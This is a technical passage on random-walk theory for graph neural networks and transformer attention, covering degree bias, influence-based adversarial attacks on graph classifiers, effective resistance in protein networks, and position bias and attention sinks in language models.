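With one layer and no self-loops, α_0 is 1, because a walk of no steps is always at its start, and α_1 is 1/d(i). Suppose that V = 1 and that the node's own features and its neighbours' average each add 1 to the mean margin. The last column gives the actual error rate if the noise is normally distributed with variance 1 at every node.

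| Neighbours | Total collision probability | Limit on error rate | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 7.9% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 43% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 1.1 | 35% | 2.8% |
| 100 | 1.01 | 34% | 2.3% |

The bound ranks the nodes correctly but is far too high, and most of the benefit comes from the first few neighbours. Self-loops narrow the differences between nodes here, although Subramonian and colleagues say that they widen them. Adding self-loops reduces the total from 2 to 1.5 for a node with one neighbour but only from 1.1 to 1.09 for a node with ten.

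### From collisions to degree

Subramonian and colleagues say they prove that high-degree nodes tend to have a lower chance of misclassification. Their theorem is weaker than that, because it only sets an upper limit on this chance, and a node with a high limit can still have a low chance of misclassification. They note that a matching lower limit would need further assumptions about the noise.

They also acknowledge that they have no rigorous link between collision probability and degree beyond the one-layer case. A small example shows why such a link is hard to find. A node in a four-node clique has three neighbours, and its collision probabilities over walks of up to two steps sum to 1 + 1/3 + 7/27 ≈ 1.59. For a node with two neighbours, each with 99 other neighbours, the sum is about 1.51. The node with fewer neighbours has the better bound. For long walks, α_k(i) tends to Σ_j π(j)²,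 which is the same for every node, so the differences come from the early steps.

Under the symmetric normalisation S, the mean and standard deviation of the margin both grow roughly as √d(i), so this factor cancels. The theorem then replaces each collision probability with Σ_j P^k(i, j)²/d(j), which equals P^(2k)(i, i)/d(i), a return probability divided by the degree.

Subramonian and colleagues trained three-layer networks with P, S and attention on eight datasets: two citation networks, two co-author networks, the Photo and Computers datasets, and two sets of linked Wikipedia pages. Low-degree nodes generally had a higher test loss on the first six datasets, but the Wikipedia datasets showed no such bias. Wikipedia links often join pages of different classes, so extra neighbours do not reliably indicate a page's class.

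Nodes with higher degree tended to have lower collision probability and, on the first six datasets, lower loss. The paper infers that lower collision probability is associated with lower loss, but the first two associations do not guarantee the third. The experiments also do not compare nodes of equal degree, which would show whether collision probability is related to loss independently of degree.

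Training also contributes to the bias. With S, one step of gradient descent changes the loss of node i by at most an amount proportional to √d(i), and in the experiments the loss of low-degree nodes fell more slowly. All the networks eventually reached the highest training accuracy that the 1-WL test allows, often close to 100%, so limited expressive power is unlikely to cause the bias.

### Which nodes can do the most damage

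Row i of P^k describes what node i receives from others, and column i describes what it sends. Ma, Ding and Mei (2020), in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, used the columns to study how vulnerable a network is to altered inputs. They imagined someone who can alter the features of a few ordinary accounts in a social network, but who has no access to celebrity accounts or to the model's weights and predictions. Their score for node i is the column sum

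I(i) = Σ_j P^k(j, i),

which is n times the chance that a k-step walk from a random start ends at i.

The score follows from the influence theorem in three steps:

1. By the chain rule, a small change ε to the features of i changes the total loss by the sum over all nodes j of (slope of j's loss with respect to j's output) × (derivative of j's output with respect to i's features) × ε.
2. Under the equal-path assumption, the expected derivative is P^k(j, i) times a matrix that is the same for every pair of nodes.
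3. Ma and colleagues assume that every node's label has the same distribution and that the model's errors depend only on the label. The expected slope is then also the same for every j.

If we also treat the slopes and derivatives as uncorrelated, the expected change in loss is C · I(i), where C is the same for every node i. We can therefore rank the nodes from the graph alone, without knowing C.

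On the three-node path with self-loops, two layers give column-sum scores of 0.861, 1.278 and 0.861. As the walk gets longer, the scores approach nπ(i), which is proportional to degree and here equals 0.857, 1.286 and 0.857. The scores differ noticeably from these degree-based values only while the walk is far from mixing.

In a test on a GCN trained on CiteSeer, altering the nodes with the highest scores raised the loss almost in proportion to the size of the change, as the theory predicts. It raised the loss much more than choosing nodes by degree did. But the number of misclassified nodes soon stopped rising, because the score keeps counting damage to nodes that the network already gets wrong. Ma and colleagues corrected for this by choosing nodes one at a time and ignoring those that earlier choices had probably already affected. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, after they altered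 1% of the nodes, with the top 10% by degree off limits:

| Model and data | No change | Random nodes | Highest degree | Column sum | Corrected column sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Cora | 85.6 | 81.3 | 78.2 | 79.5 | 78.5 |
| GCN, CiteSeer | 75.1 | 71.3 | 67.5 | 69.9 | 65.1 |
| GCN, PubMed | 85.7 | 82.0 | 78.9 | 79.8 | 77.3 |
| Jumping knowledge, Cora | 86.2 | 68.8 | 60.7 | 71.2 | 52.7 |

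Choosing nodes by plain column sums did less damage than choosing them by degree in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and limit. With the top 30% off limits, it also did less damage than choosing at random in eight of nine cases.

### What later work found

*Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem* explains the failure by giving each node a threshold. If S is the set of altered nodes, node j becomes misclassified when Σ_(i∈S) P^k(j, i) exceeds θ_j, which is j's original margin divided by the effect of the alteration on that margin. The sum can be computed from walk probabilities, but θ_j depends on the trained model, so the paper treats the thresholds as random. If they are uniformly distributed between 0 and a, influence on j beyond a has no further effect. The plain column sum is the special case in which a is very large. With a = 0.01, this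 approach beat every earlier method in 15 of 18 settings.

In *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues (2024) do not use the equal-path assumption. They bound the probability that a limited change to the features moves a GCN's output by more than a set amount. The bound is proportional to the product of the weight norms and to a sum over normalised walks. They infer that sparse graphs are more robust, but if all nodes have the same degree, the normalised walks from each node sum to 1 regardless of the graph's density.

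*A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, October 2026) again makes degree central. It allows changes at every node but limits their total squared size. In a linear GCN, a change ΔX moves the output by S^k ΔX W, where W is the product of the weight matrices. The change that moves the output most follows the leading eigenvector of S, so its size at each node is proportional to √d(i), whatever the depth or the rest of the graph's structure. For example, a node of degree 16 receives twice the change of a node of degree 4.

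This result is about how far the outputs move in total, not the number of errors. To change the prediction for one node t, the best allocation again depends on the walk, and follows S^k(i, t). When Mafi and colleagues altered five features among the neighbours of each target on Cora, they changed 19.0% of the predictions, compared with 16.5% for Nettack, an established method. The methods also choose features differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the walk.

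### Resistance and errors in protein networks

In *Effective Resistance and Graph Neural Network Reliability in Tissue-Specific Interactomes*, Shen (2026) asks whether a trained model makes larger errors on nodes that are electrically remote from the rest of the graph. An interactome is a network of interactions between proteins. The study uses 24 interactomes, one per tissue, with 591 to 3,480 proteins each. The model predicts which of 121 biological processes each protein takes part in, and a curator would like to know which predictions to distrust.

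Shen ranks proteins by their total resistance to all others. On this graph, as on many large graphs, the resistance between nodes i and j is close to 1/d(i) + 1/d(j), where d is degree, with a median departure of about 4%. Low-degree nodes therefore have higher resistance, and they are also harder to classify, so raw resistance would appear to predict errors even if it added nothing to degree. To correct for this, Shen regresses the logarithm of each node's resistance measure on the logarithm of its degree and keeps only the residual. Degree accounts for more than 99% of the variation, so little variation remains to test.

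Shen tested GraphSAGE models with two, four or six layers on networks not used in training. Shen then used a regression to predict each protein's loss from the model's uncertainty, the protein's degree and number of labels, its neighbours' average degree, the density of links among those neighbours, and the number of proteins within two steps. Finally, Shen added the resistance remainder to measure how much more of the variation in loss the regression explained.

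Adding any variable, even noise, improves such a fit slightly, so Shen shuffled the remainders among the proteins 1,000 times and used the average improvement as a baseline.

| Setting | Additional share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Shuffled remainders | 0.021% |
| Two layers | 0.084% |
| Four layers | 0.094% |
| Six layers | 0.115% |
| Six layers, rewired networks | 0.032% |

The six-layer result is 5.6 times the floor and exceeds it in 19 of the 24 networks. Remote proteins had higher losses, as expected from oversquashing. For the last row, Shen rewired each network without changing any degree and retrained the model. The effect almost vanished, which suggests that it does not come from the degrees alone. This control is imperfect, because rewiring also cut the model's F1 score from 0.90 to 0.60.

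The effect is too small to matter in practice. The remainder explains only 0.37% of the variation that the other variables leave unexplained. When Shen used it to help decide which predictions to trust, a standard measure of error fell only from 0.0405 to 0.0404.

The oversquashing explanation also failed a test. If oversquashing causes the effect, the effect should be strongest for proteins with few others within two steps. It appeared strongest for those proteins, but they also have low degrees, and the pattern disappeared among proteins of similar degree. The increase with depth is also weak evidence, since the confidence intervals for two and six layers overlap. More generally, Saber and Salehi-Abari point out that resistance has no clear threshold above which oversquashing occurs.

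### How much walks add to degree

Different kinds of evidence support the three statistics. A theorem relates collision probability to errors, but it gives only an upper limit, and only for linear networks. The column sum approximates a change in loss under strong assumptions, but inferring errors from loss failed in practice. No theorem connects resistance to a trained model's errors, but Shen's study is the only one of the three that directly measures what a walk statistic adds to the prediction once degree is known.

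The attack experiments come close to such a test, and in them plain column sums did worse than degree throughout. The corrected versions usually did better than degree, but Ma and colleagues did not apply the same correction for overlap to the degree rule, so part of the gain may come from spreading the altered nodes across the graph.

Walks may be more useful when they measure something that degree does not, such as where the training labels are. *Towards Label Position Bias in Graph Neural Networks* (2023) uses personalised PageRank to score how close each test node is to the labelled nodes. According to Subramonian and colleagues' survey, this score was more strongly associated with performance than degree was.

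## The same analysis applied to attention in language models

A transformer, the design behind most language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes an embedding for each. Only its attention layers move information between tokens. An attention layer scores each pair of tokens by comparing a query vector computed from token i with a key vector computed from token j. As in a GAT, softmax turns each token's scores into weights A(i, j) that add up to 1. A layer with one such set of weights, called a head, computes

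H_new = A H W,

where W is the value matrix. This is a linear GCN layer with A in place of P, so A is the transition matrix of a walk on the tokens. Over k layers the matrices multiply to A_k … A₂A₁. Row i of this product is the distribution of a k-step walk from token i that uses the last layer's matrix for its first step. Abnar and Zuidema proposed the product in 2020 as a way to visualise attention, under the name attention rollout.

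Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers through the Lens of Graph Neural Networks*, points out that a transformer in which every token sees every other is a GAT on a complete graph. The proof that GAT embeddings converge, even though the weights differ between layers, therefore also applies to stacks of pure attention layers, where the effect is called rank collapse. In image models, every token usually sees every other, and Bermano (2025), in *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains*, uses the stationary distribution of an attention matrix to rank the importance of image tokens. In most language models, the same calculation would always rank the first token highest.

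### The first token absorbs the walk

Language models learn to predict the next token, so a causal mask stops each token from attending to later ones. The graph becomes directed, and a walk can only stay where it is or move to an earlier token. The first token can attend only to itself, so a walk that reaches it never leaves, which makes it an absorbing state.

Take three tokens with uniform causal attention, so that each token gives equal weight to every token it can see. The rows of A are (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). For two layers, the third token's weight on the first is 1/3 · 1 + 1/3 · 1/2 + 1/3 · 1/3 = 11/18. The table shows how the third token's weight is spread:

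| Layers | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 11/18 | 5/18 | 1/9 |
| 3 | 85/108 ≈ 0.79 | 19/108 | 1/27 |
| limit | 1 | 0 | 0 |

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) gives an exact formula for any number of tokens. With three tokens, the weight on the first after k layers is 1 − 2(1/2)^k + (1/3)^k, which reaches 99.8% after ten layers.

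The hitting time of the first token measures how quickly this happens in longer texts. If T(n) is the expected number of steps from token n to the first token, conditioning on the first step gives T(2) = 2 and T(n) = T(n − 1) + 1/(n − 1) for larger n, so T(n) grows like the logarithm of n. It is 2.5 steps for three tokens and about 9.2 for 2,048. With 24 layers of uniform attention, the last of 2,048 tokens would have 99.99% of its weight on the first.

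### When attention is not uniform

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove that the first token absorbs all the weight even if attention depends on the text. They assume that the query and key matrices stay below a fixed size in every layer, and that the products of the value matrices do too. There are no residual connections or feed-forward layers. Their Theorem 4.1 states that for some ε > 0 and C < 1, the weight of token i on any token j after the first is at most

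C(1 − (j − 1)ε)^t

after t + 1 layers.

As in the proof for GATs, the assumptions ensure that every visible token has a weight of at least ε. A walk can end at token j only if it never moves to any of the j − 1 tokens before j. Those tokens together receive a weight of at least (j − 1)ε at each step, so each step multiplies the chance of avoiding them by at most 1 − (j − 1)ε.

The theorem guarantees the limit, but its bound is loose at the depths of real models. For 2,048 tokens with uniform attention, ε is at most 1/2048. After 24 layers, the upper bound on the second token's weight is still 0.99, although the true value is about 0.0001.

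Other masks change how fast the weight moves or where it ends up. With a sliding window, each token attends only to itself and a fixed number of tokens immediately before it. The first token still absorbs all the weight, but with a window of 101 tokens, a walk from the last of 1,001 tokens needs at least ten layers to reach it. With a prefix mask, the first K tokens all attend to one another, and the weight settles on that group, with each member keeping a positive share.

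Wu and colleagues connect these results to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive large attention weights regardless of their meaning. Earlier work had found sinks at the first token under a sliding window and at all prefix tokens under a prefix mask, the same positions where the weight concentrates in the limit according to the theorems. But the theorems concern the product of many layers, whereas a sink is a large weight in one layer. With uniform attention, no layer has a sink, yet the product still collapses. In one two-layer network they trained, attention was nearly uniform in the first layer, but in the second layer between 60% and 99% of each later token's attention weight was on the first token. Both layers had the same mask, so training must have produced that difference.

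### Positional encodings pull the other way

Most language models also encode the distance between tokens in the attention scores. ALiBi, one such encoding, uses a decay mask that subtracts m(i − j) from the score between token i and an earlier token j, so within a layer the weight on a token d places back falls like e^(−md).

Over t + 1 layers, the steps of any walk that ends d places back add up to d, so its probability carries the same factor e^(−md) however it divides the distance. The number of such walks is the binomial coefficient C(t + d, d), which grows with d. Wu and colleagues show that the total weight is of the order of C(t + d, d) e^(−md), which peaks near

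d = t/(e^m − 1).

If all content scores are equal and the start of the text is far away, each step goes back 1/(e^m − 1) tokens on average, and the formula for the peak is exact up to rounding. For m = 0.8, the peak is about four tokens back after six layers and 25 after 32 layers. The peak therefore moves further back as layers are added, even though each layer gives the most weight to the nearest tokens.

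Rotary encoding (RoPE) instead rotates the queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions. Under restrictive conditions on those angles, Wu and colleagues derive a much gentler decay, of the form e^(−cd²θ²), where θ is a small rotation per token. They then claim the same form for several layers, multiplied by the number of walks. This step wrongly assumes that the squared step lengths of a walk add up to at least d²/2, which can fail for more than two steps. The squares of ten equal steps add up to only d²/10, so the decay weakens with depth more than the theorem allows. Correcting this strengthens the conclusion that depth favours earlier tokens.

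### A retrieval task with the answer in different places

To test the theory, Wu and colleagues trained small attention networks on sequences of eight items, each followed by its label. A ninth item matched at least one of the eight, and the network had to output the matching label. In training, the answer was equally likely to be at any position. In testing, the same item appeared at two positions with different labels, and the researchers compared accuracy when the correct label was at one position or the other. The table gives the advantage of the first position over the last, in percentage points:

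| Network | No encoding | Decay mask | RoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 7.7 | −7.3 | −0.2 |
| 6 layers | 10.6 | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| 2 layers, residual | 26.6 | −16.4 | 39.4 |
| 6 layers, residual | 13.8 | 8.7 | 43.6 |

Without residual connections, the results agree with the theory. Adding layers increases the bias toward the first position under every encoding, and the decay mask counteracts this more than RoPE does. With residual connections, which the theorems leave out, the results no longer follow this pattern. When there is no positional encoding, residual connections more than triple the bias at two layers, and adding more layers then reduces it.

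Another experiment tested whether the causal mask acts as an implicit positional encoding. If it did, a network with only the mask should be able to learn to prefer any position. But when the answer was always last in the training data, such a network still favoured the first position over the last by 20 points. Networks with RoPE easily learned to prefer the last position.

### Residual connections as a lazy walk

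Real transformers do have residual connections. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, model a layer with one as a step of a walk with transition matrix

R_t = (1 − λ_t)I + λ_t A_t.

The mixing coefficient λ_t is the share of layer t's output that comes from attention. Setting λ_t = 1/2 gives the lazy walk. In the three-token example, after three lazy layers the third token puts weights of 0.45, 0.25 and 0.30 on the first, second and third tokens, so the middle token now has the least. As in a GCN, the lazy walk only postpones the collapse, and after 30 layers the first token has 99.96% of the weight.

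Their Theorem 5.5 states when the collapse does not occur. If the λ_t have a finite sum over infinitely many layers, every token keeps some weight on itself, whereas an infinite sum moves all the weight to the first token. The conditions resemble those of Wu and colleagues, with a limit on the positional terms and a stricter limit on the value matrices.

The matrices are triangular, so a token's weight on itself is the product of its diagonal entries, each at least 1 − (1 − ε)λ_t. If the λ_t have a finite sum, this product stays above zero. If the sum is infinite, the weight outside the first j − 1 tokens goes to zero, because each layer multiplies it by at most 1 − (j − 1)ελ_t and the product of these bounds is zero.

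With uniform attention and coefficients 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ..., which sum to 1, the third token's weights on the first, second and third tokens converge to about 0.31, 0.22 and 0.47. If the coefficients are instead 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ..., their sum is infinite and the weight on the first token tends to 1, but about 6% of the weight is still on the other two tokens after 1,000 layers. Any actual model has finitely many layers and hence a finite sum, so the theorem can't be used to classify it, and in practice the size of the sum matters.

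For finite depth, Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that adding layers moves weight towards the start of the sequence, while smaller coefficients and encodings that favour recent tokens move it towards the end. This requires later tokens to attend, on the whole, to later positions, which is very nearly true of the averaged attention they measured. These opposing effects often produce a U-shape, but not always. For example, if the third of three tokens gives 98% of its attention to the second, and the second gives 99% to itself, many weakly mixing layers with coefficients adding up to 2 leave 84% of the weight on the second token.

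### Predictions for ten language models

Herasimchyk and colleagues compared the walk with measurements on ten pretrained models. They estimated each coefficient from the sizes of the layer's input X, its attention update U and their sum:

λ = (‖X + U‖ + ‖U‖ − ‖X‖) / (2‖X + U‖).

If every layer added a vector equal to the original embedding, the values would be 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. For the ALiBi models, the analysis set all content scores to zero, leaving only the mask and the decay. Doing this in the other models would also erase RoPE, so for those the analysis used average attention patterns that take the value matrices into account.

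A token's measured influence is the size of the derivative of the predicted token's probability with respect to that token's embedding. The table gives the distance between predicted and measured influence on 256-token educational web texts. This is the average distance the weight would have to move to turn the predicted profile of influence into the measured one, as a share of the text's length.

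| Model | Encoding | Layers | Attention only | λ = 1/2 | Measured λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-RW-7B | ALiBi | 36 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| MPT-7B | ALiBi | 32 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| MPT-30B | ALiBi | 48 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| BLOOM-176B | ALiBi | 70 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RoPE | 28 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | RoPE | 64 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.11 |
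| Qwen2.5-72B | RoPE | 80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-8B | RoPE | 36 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| SmolLM3-3B | RoPE | 36 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.11 |

Across three collections of text, predictions using the measured coefficients had an average distance of 0.09 from the measured influence, compared with about 0.6 for the two alternatives. This is strong evidence against a collapse onto the first token, but the alternatives are weak baselines. Both put nearly all the weight near the start, so a distance of 0.6 mostly means that measured influence lies, on average, about 60% of the way through the text. A flat profile would have a distance between 0.1 and 0.3. The predictions for Falcon-RW-7B and MPT-30B are clearly better than that, but the one for MPT-7B may not be.

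The advantage of the measured coefficients over λ = 1/2 also depends on text length. With 2,048 tokens of Wikipedia text, the measured coefficients still gave distances of at most 0.12 for the RoPE models, while λ = 1/2 gave at least 0.55. But for BLOOM-7B1, the distance was 0.14 with the measured coefficients and 0.15 with λ = 1/2.

### The U-shape before training

The coefficients come from trained models, so the comparison cannot show whether the bias comes from the architecture or from training. Chowdhury avoids this problem by measuring networks with random weights, in which queries and keys are unrelated and attention is therefore close to uniform. In an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model with 2,048 tokens, influence was high at the start, low in the middle and high again at the last token. The ranking of positions by influence had a correlation of 0.99 with the uniform model's, and removing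 RoPE made almost no difference. After training, the broad U-shape remained, with added peaks at the boundaries between documents.

The height of the right-hand peak depends on the mixing coefficient λ. After k layers, the last token keeps a share (1 − λ)^k of the weight through residual connections alone. For 24 layers, this share is 8% when λ = 0.1 but about one part in 17 million when λ = 1/2.

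Chowdhury connects the U-shape to the "lost in the middle" effect that Liu and colleagues reported in 2023, in which language models answer questions less accurately when the relevant document is in the middle of a long input. Experiments by Wu and colleagues suggest that the training data also matter. Their networks generally showed a U-shape in accuracy only if the answers in the training data were concentrated at both ends. The findings are compatible, since Chowdhury's concerns derivatives and Wu and colleagues' concerns accuracy, but neither establishes how much of the effect in large models comes from the architecture.

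### Oversquashing at the last token

Language models predict the next token from the last token's embedding, which has to summarise everything before it. Lee describes this as oversquashing and cites work showing that two long texts that differ only in their last token can have almost the same final embedding. In the uniform model without residual connections, the last of n tokens keeps a weight of only n^(−k) on itself after k layers. With λ = 1/2 it keeps at least 2^(−k), however long the text is.

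Lee also suggests that early tokens may have lower effective resistance to the end of the text because more walks connect them, but adds that the existing theory does not cover causal graphs, partly because they are bipartite. These graphs have self-loops, so they are not bipartite. The theory does not apply because their edges never lead from an earlier token to a later one. A walk that has moved to an earlier token can never return, so every commute time is infinite. The hitting time to any earlier token except the first is also infinite, because the walk may skip that token.

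Some newer designs cannot be described as random walks. The differential transformer subtracts one attention matrix from another, which Lee interprets as a way to slow oversmoothing. The resulting weights can be negative, so they are no longer probabilities, and the proofs of collapse do not apply.

### What attention weights leave out

Attention weights depend on the tokens' content, so changing a token changes the weights as well as its value. The walk includes only the effect of the changed value. Suppose a token gives weight 0.9 to a token with value 10 and weight 0.1 to a token with value 0. Raising the second token's value by a small amount δ raises the output by 0.1δ, but raising its attention score by δ lowers the output by about 0.9δ.

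A token can receive a large attention weight but contribute little to the output if the value matrix maps it to a small vector. Lee reports findings that this often happens with sink tokens. Real layers also have several heads, each with its own value matrix. Herasimchyk and colleagues average the heads' attention weights in their theorems, which hides cases where the heads' outputs cancel.

Chowdhury leaves out feed-forward layers because they do not move information between tokens. But they can pass on what arrives by one walk and block what arrives by another, as the ReLU gates in a GCN can. They also alter the queries and keys of the next layer.

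For these reasons, a product of attention matrices does not measure causal influence. Measuring that requires changing something and observing the result. Herasimchyk and colleagues did this by setting token embeddings to zero one at a time. The average distance between the walk's predictions and the measured effects was 0.10, close to the result with derivatives.

They also multiplied the attention updates in six models by 0.8 or 1.2 and predicted how influence would shift. The predicted direction was correct in all 24 comparisons, although four of the shifts were too small to distinguish from zero. The comparisons are also not independent, since influence that leaves the start of a text tends to reappear at the end. The predicted sizes were less accurate. In BLOOM-7B1, weaker attention was predicted to reduce the first 26 tokens' share of influence by 1.21 percentage points, but the measured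 reduction was 0.74. The walk keeps the original attention weights fixed, whereas changing one layer of the model alters the attention in every later layer.
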